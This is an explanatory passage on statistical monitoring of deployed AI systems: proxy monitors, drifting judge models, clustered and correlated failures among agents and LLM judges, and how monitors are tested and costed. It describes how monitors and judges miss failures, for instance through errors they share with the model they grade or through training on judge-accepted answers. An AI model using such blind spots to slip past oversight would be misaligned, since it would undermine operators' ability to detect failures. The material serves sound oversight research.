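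One kind of change allows a firm conclusion without any labels. When developers replace a model with a new version, they can run both on the same cases. Where the two give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong. The new version's failure rate therefore can't exceed the old one's by more than the share of cases on which they disagree:

new failure rate − old failure rate ≤ share of disagreements.

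If the old and new versions of the model disagree on 0.5% of cases, the update can raise the failure rate by at most half a percentage point. This is true even if the right answers have changed, because both versions are judged against the same answers. In Balachandran's experiments, with a tolerance of one percentage point, 56% of the checks on harmless updates ended without using any labels.

The comparison can't show whether the old model was still good enough, and a high rate of disagreement doesn't prove harm. But some changes that look routine are harmful. Shrinking a model by halving the rank of a weight matrix lowered accuracy by a median of 14 points, while storing its weights with fewer bits had almost no effect on its answers.

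### A monitor that learns from outcomes

Operators can also use outcomes to update the proxy itself. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) tested this on robots that follow written instructions. The monitor is a small network that reads the internal activations of the robot's control model and predicts whether the current run will fail. Developers usually train such a monitor once and freeze it. Jadhav and colleagues instead used the outcome of every run to refit only the monitor's last layer. The fitting procedure also pulls that layer towards its original weights, so a few early outcomes can't change it much.

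They compared the two versions in simulation, where conditions changed without notice, usually every 60 runs. They used AUROC to measure how well each monitor ranked failed runs above successful runs of the same task. The learning monitor did better on four of five test suites, but its gains were only 0.02 to 0.05. The table shows the difference for each type of change in the four suites that shared the same types. A positive number means the learning monitor did better.

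| Change | Long tasks | Kitchen tasks | Spatial tasks | Spatial tasks, retrained robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimmer light | +0.065 | +0.033 | +0.059 | −0.013 |
| Recoloured objects | −0.047 | +0.064 | +0.058 | −0.018 |
| Moved camera | +0.066 | +0.003 | −0.004 | −0.006 |
| Mechanical wear | +0.030 | +0.046 | −0.011 | −0.012 |
| Light and objects together | +0.044 | +0.063 | +0.129 | +0.009 |
| Return to normal | +0.024 | +0.094 | +0.002 | 0.000 |

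The learning monitor had an advantage in all four suites only when the light and objects changed together. Each result is a single estimate without an error margin, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The researchers also left out the first 20 runs after each change, when the learning monitor's advantage was smaller.

The results on real robots were clearer. Jadhav and colleagues replayed 434 recorded runs of four control models, with an unannounced switch to another task or another version of the model. After the switch, the frozen monitor's average AUROC was 0.54, close to chance, and the learning monitor's was 0.66. Both scored 0.53 in the first ten runs after a switch, but in runs 21 to 30 the learning monitor scored 0.71 and the frozen one 0.51.

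Before any switch, the learning monitor did worse than the frozen one on the original task, scoring 0.56 against 0.62. In simulation, a version that discarded its old data and started afresh whenever a test detected drift ranked failures less well than the frozen monitor on all six suites, including the one the researchers had used to design their method.

Another monitor used no outcomes after the initial training and measured how far each run's activations were from those of early successful runs. It did better than the learning monitor on the kitchen tasks (0.81 versus 0.75) but worse on the long tasks (0.66 versus 0.74). This distance is a good proxy for failure when unusual runs tend to fail, and operators need outcomes to find out whether they do.

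The researchers also used outcomes to keep false alarms near 10%. After each successful run, the monitor raises its alarm threshold by 0.045 if it gave a false alarm and lowers it by 0.005 if it didn't. One false alarm in ten successes therefore leaves the threshold unchanged. Across whole suites, the monitor gave false alarms on 8% to 9% of successful runs, but on 19% to 37% when light and objects changed together.

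All of this assumes that someone correctly reports the outcome of every run before the next one starts. A bank that waits 60 days to learn its outcomes would be refitting its proxy to fraud from two months earlier.

### When the judge changes

A proxy can also become misleading even if the monitored system and its inputs stay the same. Many operators use a judge model from an outside provider, which may update it without notice. A stricter judge then makes the system look worse even though its failure rate hasn't changed, as happened with the stricter graders. The judge described earlier catches 80% of failures and passes 95% of successes, so at a true failure rate of 2% it marks 6.5% of cases as failures. If an update lowers the 95% to 90%, it marks 11.4%, close to the 11.0% that the old version would mark if the true failure rate rose to 8%.

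In *MOSS*, Nesen, Reddy and colleagues (2026) describe how the retailer Target guards against this. A judge model scores product recommendations from 1 to 10 every four hours. Judges can be very sensitive to small changes in their setup. When the team adjusted the prompt's scoring instructions and answer format for o3, its AUROC for detecting bad recommendations fell from 0.87 to 0.83. The same adjustment lowered GPT-5's from 0.84 to 0.53, close to chance.

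MOSS issues a warning if a round of scores falls at least 1.5 points below the average of the past seven days, or if the gap between the seven-day and 30-day averages reaches one point. It runs similar checks on the share of low scores. A sudden two-point rise in scores also triggers an alert, because a jump in quality is more likely to be a data problem than a real improvement.

The comparison of averages can miss a slow decline because the 30-day average falls too. If scores fall steadily, the seven-day average is below the 30-day average by about 11.5 times the daily fall. A fall of 0.05 points a day therefore produces a gap of less than 0.6 points. Neither check on the average score would ever trigger a warning, even though the score would fall three points in 60 days. A fixed lower limit on the average score would catch this decline.

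None of these checks shows whether a change came from the judge or from the recommendations. To find out, Nesen and colleagues suggest having the judge periodically score the same fixed set of cases. Operators who already correct the judge with fresh random samples of checked cases need this less. The team chose MOSS's warning levels by judgment and has not yet measured how long MOSS takes to detect a change or how often it raises false alarms.

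## When failures depend on one another

Failures of the monitored system often share a cause, just as an updated judge misgrades many cases for a single reason. A software update can break every request that uses one feature, one user can send the same awkward question twenty times, and one badly scanned contract can spoil every answer about it. In the Claude incident of August 2025, one routing fault could affect many messages from the same user. An agent can also pass its mistakes on to other agents that work from its output.

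### What clusters do to a count

Suppose cases arrive in clusters of *m*, and the outcomes of any two cases in the same cluster have a correlation of ρ. The variance of a cluster's total then has *m* terms for the single cases and m(m − 1) terms for the pairs, each ρ times as large. Compared with independent cases, the variance is larger by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

which statisticians call the design effect. With clusters of ten and a correlation of 0.3, it is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so 100 cases are only as informative as 100 / 3.7, or about 27, independent ones. In the earlier example of documents that shared a template, all ten succeeded or failed together. The correlation was therefore 1, and 100 documents were worth ten.

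The correlation alone doesn't determine how often a window raises an alarm, so suppose that in 30% of batches all ten documents succeed or fail together, and that in the rest each document succeeds or fails independently. The outcomes of any two documents in a batch then have a correlation of 0.3, and the overall failure rate doesn't change. The table compares the earlier monitors with and without this clustering, for windows that hold whole batches.

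| Monitor and failure rate | Independent cases | Clustered cases |
|---|---|---|
| Window of 100, alarm at 6 failures, rate 2% | 1.5% | 6% |
| Window of 200, alarm at 11 failures, rate 2% | 0.25% | 11% |
| Window of 200, alarm at 11 failures, rate 8% | 93% | 75% |
| At least one alarm in fifty windows of 200, alarm at 22 failures, rate 5% | 2.4% | about 90% |

Clustering makes false alarms more common and real changes harder to detect. The larger window also loses nearly all its advantage. One batch that fails entirely puts ten failures in the window, and almost any other failure then sets off the alarm.

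Dependence between failures affects random checks much less. If people check 100 of 10,000 answers at random, only four or five pairs are likely to come from the same batch, and the design effect is about 1.03. If they instead read ten whole batches to save time, they would learn about as much as from 27 independent answers.

Operators can estimate the design effect from past outcomes. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, did this for sequences of agent tasks by calculating how strongly each outcome correlated with the next ten. The largest design effect was 1.15, which hardly matters. However, they drew the tasks from a generator, so the tasks had no users or documents in common. Live traffic could be much more clustered.

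Some methods assume that failures are independent. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) updates confidence in a car's traffic-cone detector by counting the video frames in which the detector misses too many cones. The method assumes that successive windows are independent, and its formula counts every frame as a separate piece of evidence. After *n* frames, the remaining uncertainty is 2 / (n + 2), or about 2% for 100 frames. But a cone that the detector misses in one frame is probably still hard to see in the next. If 100 frames provided only as much evidence as 27 independent ones, the uncertainty would be about 7%.

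### Guarantees that allow dependence

The betting monitor can tolerate dependence because its guarantee rests on a different condition. The gambler's bet on a case is fair or worse for her as long as

P(the case fails, given everything that happened before) ≤ 5%.

If this is true of every case, she can't expect to profit, no matter how the cases depend on one another. So the probability of ever raising a false alarm is still at most 5%.

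Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, use the same principle to check whether an agent's surroundings still behave as its designers assumed. The designers' model gives a range of probabilities for the next event, based on everything that has happened so far. The researchers don't assume that the surroundings stay the same or that only the latest event matters. In one example, a step to the right should succeed with a probability between 65% and 85%. A bet that multiplies wealth by 1.1 after a success and 0.4 after a failure is acceptable because, within that range, the average multiplier is at most 0.995. If wind raises the chance of success to 95%, the average multiplier becomes 1.065 and the gambler's wealth can grow.

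A monitor can raise too many false alarms even when each case, considered alone, has an acceptable probability of failure. Bhardwaj and colleagues give an extreme example, which also applies to failures. Suppose the limit is 50%, and a single coin toss decides whether every case succeeds or every case fails. Each case has a 50% chance of failing, which is within the limit. But if a gambler's wealth rises by half after each failure, eight failures in a row turn 1 unit into 25.6. The monitor therefore raises an alarm half of the time, although its designers intended a false-alarm rate of 5%.

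The clustered documents also violate the condition. At a failure rate of 2%, if the first document in a batch fails, the second fails with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.02, or about 31%. When all ten documents in a batch fail, the wealth of the gambler in the running example is multiplied by 1.6¹⁰, or about 110. Her wealth never falls below 1 unit in a CUSUM, so one such batch is enough to set off an alarm at 20 units. About 0.6% of batches fail entirely, so this happens about once every 1,700 cases, even though the long-run failure rate stays at 2%.

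Whether operators want that alarm depends on what they will do in response. An engineer who can repair a bad template would want to know at once, before more documents use it. But a burst of failures that has already ended is a poor reason to withdraw the whole system and hand its work to human staff.

For the decision to withdraw, the monitor can bet once per batch instead of once per document. After each batch, it multiplies the gambler's wealth by

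1 + λ × (share of the batch that failed − 0.05).

This requires only that the expected share of failures in the next batch, given the earlier batches, is at most 5%. The documents within a batch can depend on one another in any way. With the best fixed bet, this monitor needs roughly 1,100 cases to detect a failure rate of 8% in the clustered example, compared with about 400 for independent cases. Operators must also know which cases belong together before they see the outcomes, and they can easily overlook a cause that connects several batches.

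Bhardwaj and colleagues use betting for the opposite purpose, to certify that a system is reliable. They simulated 8,000 sequences for each of six bet sizes, and at most 4.7% of sequences at any bet size produced a false certificate, below the permitted 5%. Those sequences were independent, so only the proof, not this experiment, supports the claim that the method tolerates dependence. The certificate is permanent once issued, and they confirmed that it stayed in force through 340 consecutive failures. Operators who hold one therefore still need an alarm to detect later failures.

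### Thresholds that fail in sequence

A monitor can also create dependence between its own alarms. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *ConfGuard*, found this in a monitor for maintenance agents, which read a machine's sensors and order repairs. A predictor estimates how many cycles of use the machine has left. The true number can't rise, and it can't fall by more than one with each cycle. The monitor therefore compares each new estimate with the last few it accepted and calls a person if it doesn't fit.

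The researchers set the thresholds so that about 5% of healthy windows would exceed them, treating each window separately. They then ran the monitor on 100 simulated aircraft engines. When the monitor compared each estimate with the last five accepted ones, it flagged 14% of healthy windows. For the worst-affected tenth of engines, it flagged about a third or more.

One reason is that each window covers 30 cycles and shares 29 with the next, so one odd reading affects many windows. The other is that the monitor leaves rejected estimates out of its history. If the estimate has moved for a legitimate reason, the monitor keeps comparing new estimates with old ones, so one rejection can lead to many more. With a history of 30 accepted estimates instead of five, the monitor flagged only 2.7% of healthy windows.

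Arunkumar and colleagues solve the problem by treating each engine's whole history as one observation. They run the complete monitor on *m* healthy engines and loosen the thresholds until

(sum of the shares flagged on each engine + 1) / (m + 1) ≤ 5%.

With 50 engines, the average share flagged can be at most 3.1%. With 19, the smallest number that can work, the monitor must not flag any windows. After being recalibrated in this way with the short history, the monitor flagged 3.4% of healthy windows. As with betting once per batch, the windows of one engine can depend on one another in any way, as long as the engines are comparable.

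Looser thresholds also let more attacks go undetected. On simulated machines that ran until they failed, the recalibration reduced the average share of healthy windows flagged from 9.8% to 3.3%. But a hidden attacker could then trigger a needless repair in 12.3% of healthy windows, up from 7.6%. The 5% is also an average over machines, so the monitor may still flag one machine far more often. Another dataset, from a metro train's compressed-air unit, contained only two of the 19 complete histories required.

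### Agents that share a model

Designers sometimes give a task to two agents so that one can make up for the other's failures. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often both fail by having one agent hand its work to another on 6,000 retail and finance tasks and scoring both with ordinary code. Both agents used the same model, Mistral Small. The first failed in 39.4% of tasks and the second in 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed in 14.6% of tasks, but both failed in 36.3%. In 90% of the tasks where at least one agent failed, both did.

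This overlap helps when a task needs both agents to succeed, because their failures are concentrated in fewer tasks. Both succeeded in 59.7% of tasks, compared with the 38.1% expected if their failures were independent. The overlap is harmful when one agent is the other's backup, because they fail together about two and a half times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

Some of the overlap may arise because the second agent inherits the first one's mistakes, but that can't explain all of it. In another arrangement, three agents each received the same task and never saw one another's work. Pairs using the same model still failed together in about 83% of the tasks where either failed.

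The researchers then gave the second agent in the handoff a different model. They measured the dependence with an odds ratio, which is the odds that the second agent fails after the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails after the first has succeeded. The ratio was about 780 when both agents used the same model, 130 with another model from the same company and 110 with a model from a different company. Changing the model weakened the dependence but left much of it in place. Changing the company as well made no consistent difference.

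Comparing the share of failures that overlap would have been misleading, because the replacement from the same company was a weaker model. It failed in 51% of tasks, often alone, which lowered the share that overlapped. That share was 74% with this model and 79% with the model from a different company, so using a second supplier would have appeared to make matters worse.

These agents were fairly weak, and the researchers tried only one replacement of each kind in this comparison. Dependence also appeared with a stronger model, Grok 4.5. As the first agent, it failed on only 33 of 1,901 tasks, but the second agent failed on all 33.

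A statistical model of the dependence may not give operators a safe estimate for the whole chain. In one simulation, Bhardwaj and colleagues considered three agents that each succeed 60% of the time, with any two both succeeding 46.5% of the time. Under a standard model of dependence, all three succeed 39.2% of the time, but the true figure can be as low as 33.0% with the same results for single agents and pairs. In that worst case, the standard model's lower bounds, which should have been correct 95% of the time, were correct in 36% of simulations with 250 tasks and 1% with 2,000, because the additional data made the bounds more precise without correcting the model.

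It is safer to run the whole chain and count its failures. If that isn't possible, operators can calculate the lowest success rate consistent with everything they have measured. In one group of four agents, all four succeeded in 53.3% of tasks. The lowest rate consistent with the results for single agents and pairs was 24.6%. Adding the results for groups of three raised it to 41.2%.

### Judges that miss the same cases

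A monitor can also make the same mistakes as the system it watches. Suppose a model fails in 8% of cases and a judge reaches the wrong verdict in 10%. If their errors are independent, the judge misses 10% of the failures and catches 90%. If they tend to err on the same cases, then

share of cases where both err = pq + φ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)),

where *p* and *q* are the two error rates and φ is the correlation between the errors. The table shows the effect. In every row the judge is right in 90% of all cases, so its overall accuracy gives no hint of the problem.

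| Correlation between the errors | Failures caught | Successes wrongly marked as failures | Rise in the judge's count when failures go from 2% to 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 4.8 points |
| 0.07 | 83% | 9% | 4.4 points |
| 0.21 | 69% | 8% | 3.6 points |
| 0.56 | 33% | 5% | 1.7 points |

The last column assumes that the percentages in the two columns before it stay the same when the failure rate changes. When errors are strongly shared, the monitor detects less than a third of the real six-point rise in the failure rate.

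The three positive correlations come from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They measured correlations between judges rather than between a judge and the model it monitors, so the table is only an illustration. On 400 pairs of answers where the better one was known, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The average correlation was 0.21 among ten judges built from five small open-weight models, and 0.07 between a frontier judge and an open-weight one.

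*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* found that using a different model reduces dependence between failures, but that isn't always enough. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier judges from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as three Gemini judges (0.40). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that models' errors are more strongly correlated when the models are accurate or come from the same developer.

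A proxy taken from the monitored model itself can be an even worse check. For example, GPT-4o-mini kept repeating the same mistakes in Şenol's long conversations.

### How many judges a panel is worth

Operators often use several judges and trust a verdict more when the judges agree. The design effect also applies to judges, because the verdicts on one case form a cluster. The ten open-weight judges have a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.206 = 2.85, so they provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges, and the three frontier judges provide as much as 1.4.

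*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Together, the judges were worth 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% for nine independent judges of the same quality. At the measured correlation, adding more similar judges could not raise the total above 2.6 independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) also reports 2.6 for a panel of 21 judge configurations.

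Some of this agreement may reflect ambiguous questions rather than faulty judges. Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct, but those people were divided on some questions. Kohli found that this disagreement explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

Counting each judge's vote as separate evidence can change whether a difference is statistically significant. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 pairs of good and bad answers and had ten judges vote on each pair. In one category of questions, a test that counted the 1,000 votes separately found a significant difference in 79% of samples, while a test that counted each pair once did so in 52%. In two other categories, the two tests almost always agreed.

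*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found less overlap when it compared Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as graders of agents' work. On average, their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. The graders also had distinct habits, such as GPT-5.4 often treating optional conditions in coding tasks as requirements. As with the agents, interpreting these figures requires knowing the error rates, because two independent graders would overlap by about 5% if each erred in 10% of cases, but by about 18% if each erred in 30%.

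Models can make the same error without shared training, because some wrong answers are attractive. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore adjusts for how often other models choose each wrong answer. This adjustment matters for explaining why two models resemble each other, but it matters less to an operator, who misses the failure whatever caused the shared error.

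Mixing weaker and stronger judges adds independent evidence but does not always make the verdicts more accurate. Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight judges to six frontier ones, which took the panel from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. The majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a majority vote of only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

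### Testing a judge on the model's own failures

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that developers should test a judge on the monitored model's own errors, because a judge that catches most of the wrong answers in a standard collection may still accept the ones this model tends to make.

Repeated checks don't solve the problem. Suppose a judge misses ten of 100 failures. If the checks were independent, a second would leave about one undetected and a third would probably leave none. But suppose the judge always misses eight of the failures and misses each of the other 92 only about 2% of the time. It still misses about ten on the first check, but repeating the check never brings the number below eight.

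A judge that accepts a model's errors may just be lenient. To separate leniency from shared errors, *Verification Mirage* (2026) gives each judge wrong answers from its own model and from other models, without revealing their origin, and compares how often the judge accepts each kind. Operators can run the same comparison before they choose a judge.

The result can become outdated when the monitored model improves. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models that answered questions with 15 that checked the answers. The errors of the weaker answering models were more obvious, such as self-contradictions, and so were easier to reject. An upgrade may therefore reduce the number of failures but leave those the judge is least able to recognise.

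Training a model on answers that the judge accepted can make the problem worse. Suppose a model fails in 10 of every 100 cases, and the judge catches seven of those failures and misses three. If developers retrain the model on the accepted answers, the training data will include the missed failures as examples of good work. The failure rate on the dashboard might fall from 7% to 1% while users still receive wrong answers in 3% of cases. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) conjectures that the missed failures persist, and recommends a judge whose errors are as unrelated as possible to the model's. Checking answers exactly with ordinary code, where possible, avoids the problem.

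Random human checks also protect against shared errors, because the correction described earlier measures what the judge misses. The estimate remains unbiased, but shared errors reduce the amount of human checking the judge saves. At a failure rate of 8%, the judge with independent errors makes an estimate from 100 human-checked cases about as precise as one from 152 cases without a judge. With the judge whose errors have a correlation of 0.56, the equivalent is only 109 cases. Kohli cites a proof that when a judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no such correction can reduce the number of human checks by more than half.

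## How a monitor is tested

Lowering any monitor's alarm threshold can help it detect more harmful changes, but it also causes more false alarms. A comparison of two monitors' detection rates therefore means little unless they have the same false alarm rate.

### The same false-alarm budget

To compare monitors fairly, testers first run each one on streams whose failure rate stays within the limit, and adjust the thresholds until all the monitors raise false alarms at the same rate. They then introduce harmful changes and record how many each monitor detects and how quickly. Kumar and colleagues compared CURA with a simple token count this way.

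The result still depends on which changes the testers choose. A betting monitor designed to detect a rise to 8% can miss a rise to 6%, and a long period of good performance can delay its alarm, so the test should include changes of several sizes and at different times. It should include concept drift as well as covariate shift, because a proxy-based monitor may miss concept drift entirely. It should also include harmless changes. Without them, a monitor that reacts to any change, like the behaviour statistics in Cao and colleagues' experiment, will look excellent.

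*What Changed?* (2026) compared several standard detectors on artificial streams of 20,000 cases. Some streams never changed, and the others changed after 10,000 cases. The researchers tried to adjust each detector so that it raised no false alarms on the unchanged streams. DDM and a related detector, EDDM, raised false alarms at every setting tried. The Page–Hinkley test stopped raising them only at a threshold that made it miss every change in one family of streams, and ADWIN missed 60% of the changes in that family.

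Zero false alarms is a loose standard here because the researchers used ten streams of each kind. By the formula given earlier for clean records, a detector with no false alarms in ten streams could still raise a false alarm in up to 26% of streams.

The detectors that tracked errors also raised alarms for a covariate shift, a change in the inputs that leaves the right answers the same. The researchers counted these alarms as mistakes because they took an alarm to mean that the right answers had changed and the model needed retraining. An operator who only wants to know whether the failure rate has risen might count the same alarms as successes. Testers therefore have to decide which changes count as harmful before they start.

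The streams also need realistic dependence between cases. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* reports that detectors with thresholds set on shuffled data raised false alarms in 68% to 99% of runs when two real datasets were put back in their original order. Shuffling had removed the clusters and gradual drift in the real streams. The clusters explained part of the excess false alarms, but drift was the main cause. Setting the thresholds on data in the original order eliminated the false alarms, but the detectors then missed almost all of the damage that the researchers had added.

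### Average run length and delay

The average run length (the average number of cases before a false alarm) gives monitors of different designs a common budget. *Sequential Drift Detection in Deep Learning Classifiers* (2020) uses a method that keeps the chance of a false alarm at each check equal to a chosen value α, provided there has been none before. With one check per case, the average run length is 1/α, and

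P(at least one false alarm in n cases) = 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ.

If α is 1 in 100,000 and the system handles 1,000 cases a day, the first false alarm comes after 100 days on average. But the chance of one is 26% in the first 30 days and 50% by day 69.

The share of alarms that are real depends on how often the system gets worse, as well as on the average run length. This monitor raises about 3.7 false alarms a year. If one harmful change occurs each year and the monitor detects it, about 22% of its alarms are real. With one harmful change a month, the figure is about 77%.

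Mean time to detection can also mislead, because it covers only the changes that the monitor detects. A monitor that catches only one of ten changes, after 50 cases, has a shorter mean than one that catches all ten, each after 500 cases. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (Komorniczak, 2026) lists both mean time to detection and the share of changes missed among the usual measures.

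Podkopaev and Ramdas define a stricter measure, the worst-case average delay, which is the longest average delay over every possible time of the change and every possible record of cases before it. This delay has an upper limit for a CUSUM but not for the simple betting monitor, because a good record before the change slows that monitor down.

### Good rankings and bad thresholds

Researchers often judge monitors of single runs by their AUROC, which measures how well they rank failed runs above successful ones. AUROC doesn't show how many failures a monitor will catch at a given false-alarm rate. Suppose monitor A scores 60% of failures above every success and can't distinguish the other 40% from successes. Its AUROC is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Monitor B scores every failure above 80% of successes but below the remaining 20%, so its AUROC is also 0.8. If operators accept false alarms on 5%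 of successful runs, A catches 62% of failures and B catches none.

AUROC also doesn't determine where to put the threshold. If every score rises by the same amount when the system gets a new kind of task, the ranking stays the same, but more of the successful runs cross the old threshold.

In *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026), a monitor for robots raised far more false alarms on new tasks than its threshold was set to allow. The robots were simulated arms that moved objects around a table, controlled by OpenVLA-OFT, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. A run failed if the robot hadn't finished its task after 220 steps. The monitor, modelled on an earlier method called SAFE, read OpenVLA-OFT's internal activations. It was good at ranking failed runs above successful ones, and the researchers set its threshold to flag 5% of successful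 runs in validation data. On tasks it hadn't seen, it flagged an average of 26.5% of successful runs.

A high AUROC can also come from differences in run length. Another monitor measured the time since the robot's hand last moved by more than a centimetre. Over whole runs, its AUROC was 0.979. But every failed run lasted the full 220 steps, so failed runs had more time to reach a high count. Run length alone had an AUROC of 1.000. When the researchers used only an early part of each run, fixed in advance for each task, the monitor's AUROC fell to 0.637. The lower figure is the better guide to the monitor's value as an early warning, because nobody knows during a run how long it will last.

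### Whether an alarm comes in time to help

An alarm is useful only if someone can still do something about the failure. To measure this, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the complete state of the simulator and the control model every eight or ten steps. They later reran the task from each saved state at least four times, with small random changes to the movements. In some runs the robot continued the task, and in others it first carried out a fixed recovery routine, in which it stopped, let go of the object if necessary and drew back its arm.

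A saved state counts as recoverable if, by a cautious estimate, at least half of its branches would succeed. The table shows how many failed runs contained a recoverable state.

| Robot and tasks | Failed runs | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable with the routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, altered tasks | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, altered tasks | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT with noisy movements | 51 | 50 | 43 |
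| OpenVLA-OFT with noisier movements | 87 | 51 | 41 |

The routine more than doubled the number of recoverable runs in the first row but reduced it in the last two rows, so the value of an alarm depends on the response to it as well as on the monitor.

Many alarms came too late for the robot to recover. For OpenVLA-OFT on the altered tasks, the last recoverable state typically came at step 44 if the robot continued and at step 64 with the routine. The monitor that tracked the robot's hand raised its alarms on failed runs at step 133 on average. Among failed runs that had a recoverable state, every monitor raised more than half of its alarms after the last such state when the robot continued. These late alarms are weaker evidence against the monitors than they seem, because alarms at random times would also have been late in about 73% of OpenVLA-OFT's recoverable failures.

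#### The price of a false alarm

Even a late alarm can save time if the operator stops the run and starts again. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated whether restarting saves time overall. They used the time needed for one reset as their unit and assumed that a typical successful run takes a tenth of that.

In 1,000 runs of OpenVLA-OFT on the altered tasks, about 137 would fail, and the monitor that tracked the robot's hand would catch 121 of them. Stopping each one early would save 87 steps on average, equivalent to about 0.09 resets, for a total saving of about 11 resets. But the monitor would also flag 7.25% of the 863 successful runs, or about 63. Each false alarm adds the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, because someone has to reset the scene and the robot has to repeat the task. Together, the false alarms would add about 78 resets, seven times the saving.

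Acting on the alarms pays only if

false-alarm rate < (failed runs / successful runs) × (share of failures caught × saving per failure caught) / cost of a false alarm,

which here is about 1%. Even a perfect detector that recognised every failure at the first step could afford a false-alarm rate of only about 3%.

On the altered tasks, no monitor clearly cost less than never intervening for either robot, even when the alarm triggered the recovery routine instead of a reset. A rule that stopped every OpenVLA-OFT run at step 168, without using any information about the robot, cost about the same as never intervening and less than the monitor in the example. Yet the real monitors scored better on the usual measures of detection and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons. The SAFE-style monitor did reduce costs in three of six tests with noisy movements, where the robot failed more often.

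The calculation applies only to failures that waste time, because every failure in these simulations was a timeout. An early alarm is worth more if failing robots can break things. In the example, each failure the monitor caught saved 0.09 resets, and it would have to save at least 0.64 to make up for the false alarms.

### When it pays to withdraw the system

deVadoss asks the same question about withdrawing a whole system. In a simulation of 2,000 streams, a system fails in 2% of its first 1,000 cases, and then in either 8% or 20% of the next 1,000. A betting monitor watches the outcomes and hands the work to a fallback when it raises an alarm.

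The rise to 20% triggered an alarm in every stream, after 55 cases on average. The rise to 8% triggered one in only 45% of streams, after 490 cases on average. That second average leaves out the slowest detections, because the streams ended 1,000 cases after the change. Testing only the larger rise would have made the monitor look nearly perfect. The monitor would also do worse in practice, because deVadoss assumes that every outcome is known immediately and graded correctly.

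Suppose the deteriorated system fails with probability p₁ and the fallback with probability p_f. The fallback also costs *f* more per case, measured in failures, so if a failure costs $100 and the fallback costs an extra $6, *f* is 0.06. Over the next T cases, keeping the system costs p₁T and withdrawing it costs (p_f + f)T. Withdrawal pays only if

f < p₁ − p_f,

which means that the fallback must cost less per case than the failures it prevents. In the simulation, the fallback fails in 1% of cases, so its extra cost must be below 0.07 failures per case after the smaller rise and below 0.19 after the larger one. The table shows how the monitor changed the average total cost of a stream, measured in failures.

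| Extra cost of the fallback per case | After a rise to 8% | After a rise to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −16.1 | −179.3 |
| 0.06 | −2.3 | −122.7 |
| 0.08 | +2.3 | −103.8 |
| 0.15 | +18.4 | −37.7 |
| 0.20 | +30.0 | +9.5 |

Counting only failures would show an improvement in every row. In the last row, after the larger rise, the monitor reduces failures from 220 to 41, but the fallback costs more than the prevented failures would have.

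The same reasoning can help operators set the limit on the failure rate. Suppose a failure costs a bank $100, and human staff fail in 1% of cases and cost $4 more per case than the classifier. Failures and the extra expense then add up to $5 per case for the staff, the same as for a classifier that fails in 5% of cases, so the limit should be 5%. Keeping the classifier when its failure rate is 8% wastes $3 per case, and so does withdrawing it when the rate is 2%. A false alarm that keeps a classifier with a 2% failure rate out of use for 1,000 cases therefore costs as much as detecting a rise to 8% 1,000 cases late.

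### Benchmarks that reward needless alarms

Researchers often test drift detectors by replacing the classifier with one trained on recent cases whenever a detector raises an alarm, then ranking the detectors by the final accuracy each one produces. Bifet's *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* (2017) argues against this method because a detector that detects no changes can still raise accuracy when successive labels are correlated.

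Bifet, Read and colleagues (2013), in *Pitfalls in Benchmarking Data Stream Classification and How to Avoid Them*, had described this correlation in a popular dataset of Australian electricity prices. Each half-hourly label records whether the price is up or down compared with the average of the previous 24 hours. One label makes up 58% of the data and the other 42%, and they repeat themselves 87% and 83% of the time. A rule that always repeats the last label is therefore right in

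0.58 × 0.87 + 0.42 × 0.83 = 85%

of cases, although it ignores every input. If the labels were independent, it would be right in only 51%. Of 16 published classifiers that researchers had tested on these data, only six did better than this rule.

Suppose consecutive cases have the same label 85% of the time, and a classifier is right in a steady 80% of cases. If a detector never raises an alarm, the classifier is never replaced and accuracy stays at 80%. If another detector raises an alarm after every case, each replacement classifier learns from only one case and can only repeat its label, which is right 85% of the time. All of these alarms are false, but a benchmark that scores detectors by classifier accuracy ranks the second detector higher.

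Real detectors benefit in the same way. According to Komorniczak, Bifet found that replacing the classifier at fixed intervals gave better accuracy than any of the drift detectors in the 2017 study. *McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2017) found that detectors that raised more alarms usually led to higher accuracy on real data, and gave the same explanation.

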